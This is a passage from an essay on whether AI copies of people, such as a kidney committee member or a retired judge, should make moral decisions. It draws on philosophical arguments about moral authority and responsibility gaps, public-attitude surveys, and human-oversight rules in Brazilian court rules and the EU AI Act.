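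If this is right, making the copy more faithful can't help the firm. A copy could reproduce every verdict the member would have given and still have no more moral authority than the tea towel. This objection goes beyond the complaint that machines don't act for the right reasons, because it also concerns who takes responsibility for a judgement.

One weakness in applying the argument to the hospital is that people often have the authority of an office without moral authority, or the reverse. A judge who has learned little from life can still issue binding rulings, and a wise judge loses that power on retiring. So a legislature could give a machine the authority of an office even if no machine can have moral authority. The argument would have to show that only someone with moral authority should hold the office, which is more plausible for a judge who sentences people to prison than for an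 official who issues parking permits.

Institutions also act on rules and precedents that nobody personally vouches for. A hospital may allocate kidneys by a points formula written by people who have since died, and a court may follow a ruling by a judge nobody remembers. We don't usually think this wrongs the patient or the litigant. Rules are appealing partly because their results don't depend on who is on duty.

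A defender of Sparrow could answer that a person still applies the rule and can object to it, and that rules and precedents come with public reasons. A patient who loses out under a points formula can check the arithmetic and argue that waiting time should count for more. If a neural network trained on the member's record decides instead, he has nothing to check. This is a good objection to an opaque copy, but the engineers could build a simpler one and publish its weights. The remaining objection is that nobody takes responsibility for each individual result, which is equally true of the formula.

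The member herself could also study the published weights and declare that she accepts them as her own. She would then come closer to standing behind the machine's decisions, although she would be endorsing a general policy without seeing the patients it affected. This would also work only if she were alive, well and still of the same opinion.

The argument is weaker against a copy of a patient. Sparrow accepts that facts can come from anyone, so Adam may ask the doctors how well his father would live. What Zack would have wanted is arguably another fact of this kind, though it is hard to establish because Zack taught that people should do what is best for the greatest number but often put his own family first. A patient preference predictor would give Adam evidence about his father's wishes, while the app that Sparrow imagines tells him what is right. Adam would still have to decide what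 to do with either answer.

### Do people accept machines making moral decisions?

Sparrow hopes that most readers will share his view of Adam. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) tested a related reaction in nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. They recruited about 240 people for each of five of the first six studies, and 485 for the drone study with two outcomes. Participants read about either a person or a machine making a decision and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job.

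| Decision | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, average of a good and a bad outcome | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

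Participants objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well, so fear of bad results can't be the whole explanation. They also thought the machines were less able than people to think and almost unable to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the difference in the ratings.

The remaining studies tested ways to reduce the aversion. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 picked the machine, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor with advice from the machine. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions made people think it slightly more able to feel, but didn't make its decisions significantly more acceptable. So a firm that gave the copy the member's own voice might do little to make its decisions more acceptable.

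In one version of the experiment, people chose between the doctor and the machine. When both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of people chose the machine. When the machine succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the machine. But when people rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. The firm would struggle to use even the favourable result, because nobody can measure a success rate for moral choices between kidney patients.

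Bigman and Gray didn't check whether people are equally averse to machines making decisions with no moral content. In the more recent *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues asked 589 Americans about a wider range of uses, 100 in all. Each person rated 12 of them, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and ticked any concerns that applied. The table shows six of the results.

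| Use of AI | Acceptability | Share who said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 62% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 67% |
| Triaging patients in an emergency department | 3.75 | 46% |
| Making decisions about your own medical treatment | 3.73 | 24% |
| Creating a version of yourself to interact with others after your death | 2.42 | 3% |

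All six fall below the neutral score of 4, which supports the earlier finding. The answers also fit the distinction between deciding for yourself and deciding for others. About 77% of people called AI risky both for asylum cases and for their own treatment, yet they found it much more acceptable for their own treatment. Among uses by organisations, those that more people thought would reduce accountability were less acceptable, even after adjusting for the other concerns. Accountability made no clear difference to how acceptable people found personal uses. They objected to the copy of oneself for another reason, with 92% calling it unnatural.

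*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites a study by Fine and colleagues in which Black participants rated courts that used AI as fairer and more legitimate than White and Hispanic participants did. People who expect unfair treatment from human judges may have less to lose from a machine. Earlier surveys also found that most people would include a preference predictor in decisions about their own care, and that many would choose an AI that reasons like a thoughtful person over other AIs. But these surveys don't show that people would want the prediction to be followed, or that they would prefer any of those AIs to a person.

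None of these studies tested a machine modelled on a named person whom the participants trusted. The machines in Bigman and Gray's experiments were generic computers called HealthComp and CompNet. The American medics saw machines tuned to resemble themselves, and the "lead medic" in the British trial was fictional. Researchers could test this by asking patients to rate their own doctor, a generic machine, and a machine trained on that doctor's decisions with the doctor's consent. If patients rated the copy the same as the generic machine, their trust in the doctor would not have carried over to the copy.

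### Who would answer for a bad decision?

Suppose the machine passes over a patient for a kidney because he missed several appointments, and he dies before another becomes available. His widow learns that he missed them because he had no car, and she asks who decided and why. The member never saw his file. The developer trained the machine but didn't choose who got the kidney. The machine can't explain itself to her in good faith, and no punishment would mean anything to it.

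The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming them can seem unfair. Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, saying that if one committed a war crime, it could be unfair to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and pointless to blame the weapon. In his later paper, Sparrow still holds that machines can't bear responsibility for moral decisions, and he notes that other philosophers disagree.

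The gap is smaller than it appears. If the member knew about the pattern in her record and said nothing when she agreed to the copy, she shares the blame. If the developer never tested for such patterns, it was careless. The hard cases are those where everyone took reasonable care. These happen with human committees too, since a careful member can make an understandable mistake. But the widow can ask that member for her reasons, and the member can admit she was wrong. If the machine made the mistake, the widow may find nobody to blame and nobody who can answer her.

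The hospital's board could answer for the decision to use the machine. This is close to Sparrow's view in 2021 that if designers or users employ AI where they can't foresee the moral questions that will arise, one or both of them become responsible for whatever it does. He adds that this may be a strong reason not to use it when the stakes are high. The board decides whether to use the machine and can withdraw it, so it makes sense to hold the board responsible. If its tests couldn't rule out rare but grave errors, the board has accepted that risk and should have to defend the choice. But even if the board can explain to the widow why it trusted the machine, it may not be able to explain why the machine decided against her husband.

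The hospital could instead have a doctor sign off on every decision, which would give the widow a named person to question. But if the doctor approves 30 recommendations in an hour, the widow can learn very little from her signature, and the doctor may be blamed for choices she had no real chance to examine. If the doctor studies each file and is willing to overrule the machine, the decision is hers. The machine is then an adviser, which is what most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred and what Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg proposed for their surgeon. Signing off therefore solves the problem to the extent that it stops the copy from deciding in anyone's place.

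Strict liability would make the hospital or the firm pay for harm even if nobody was careless. The widow wouldn't have to prove negligence, and the firm would have a reason to look for faults before its customers found them. It suits errors that everyone recognises, such as a wasted kidney. It's much harder to apply to a close choice between two patients, because one of them had to lose and a court would need a standard for deciding that the wrong one did. Sparrow uses strict liability to show that legal and moral responsibility can differ. A payment would compensate the widow but wouldn't give her the explanation she asked for.

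The three arrangements can be combined, so that the board defends the policy, a doctor answers for each decision, and the firm or the hospital pays for clear errors. But the patient has someone who made the decision and can explain it only if the doctor really reviews the cases.

### What does the law require?

Brazil's court rules already require such a person. Ferrari and colleagues describe a resolution issued in March 2025 by the National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts. Ferrari, a federal judge, served on the group that drafted it. Under the resolution, judges may use generative AI to summarise documents and help with drafts, but may not ask it what to decide. The reasoning and the judgment must be human in substance as well as form. As described, these rules would prevent a Brazilian court from letting a copy of a retired judge decide cases, however faithful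 the copy was.

Keeping the judgment human in substance may be difficult. The average Brazilian judge issues about 8.6 final rulings every working day, according to Ferrari and colleagues. That leaves about 56 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, without counting time for hearings and other orders. Several Brazilian courts now have their own AI systems that draft rulings from case files. A busy judge may follow a fluent draft without having asked the machine what to decide.

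The European Union's AI Act is broader and places extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The list, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. The Act might therefore cover the private arrangement between the two companies that chose a copy of a retired judge. Some medical uses also count as high-risk, and a kidney committee's machine could be one of them, depending on its exact purpose.

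Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. According to *Article 14 human oversight*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including those in courts, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under the Act's Annex I, which concerns products already subject to other EU safety laws.

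A copy that only checked a person's work might avoid the high-risk category. The text published by Mishcon de Reya includes an exception for AI that detects departures from earlier patterns of decision-making and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A judge could use such a copy to find rulings that didn't fit her usual approach and reconsider them. The exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, and it wouldn't cover a copy that decided cases itself.

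Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with experiments that measure how effective the overseers are. A checklist could confirm that the kidney machine has an override button and that a doctor has learned to use it. In an experiment, the hospital could give the doctor simulated files, including 40 with a clearly wrong recommendation. If she approved 30 of those, her review would give patients very little protection from the machine's mistakes, even though the hospital would pass the checklist.
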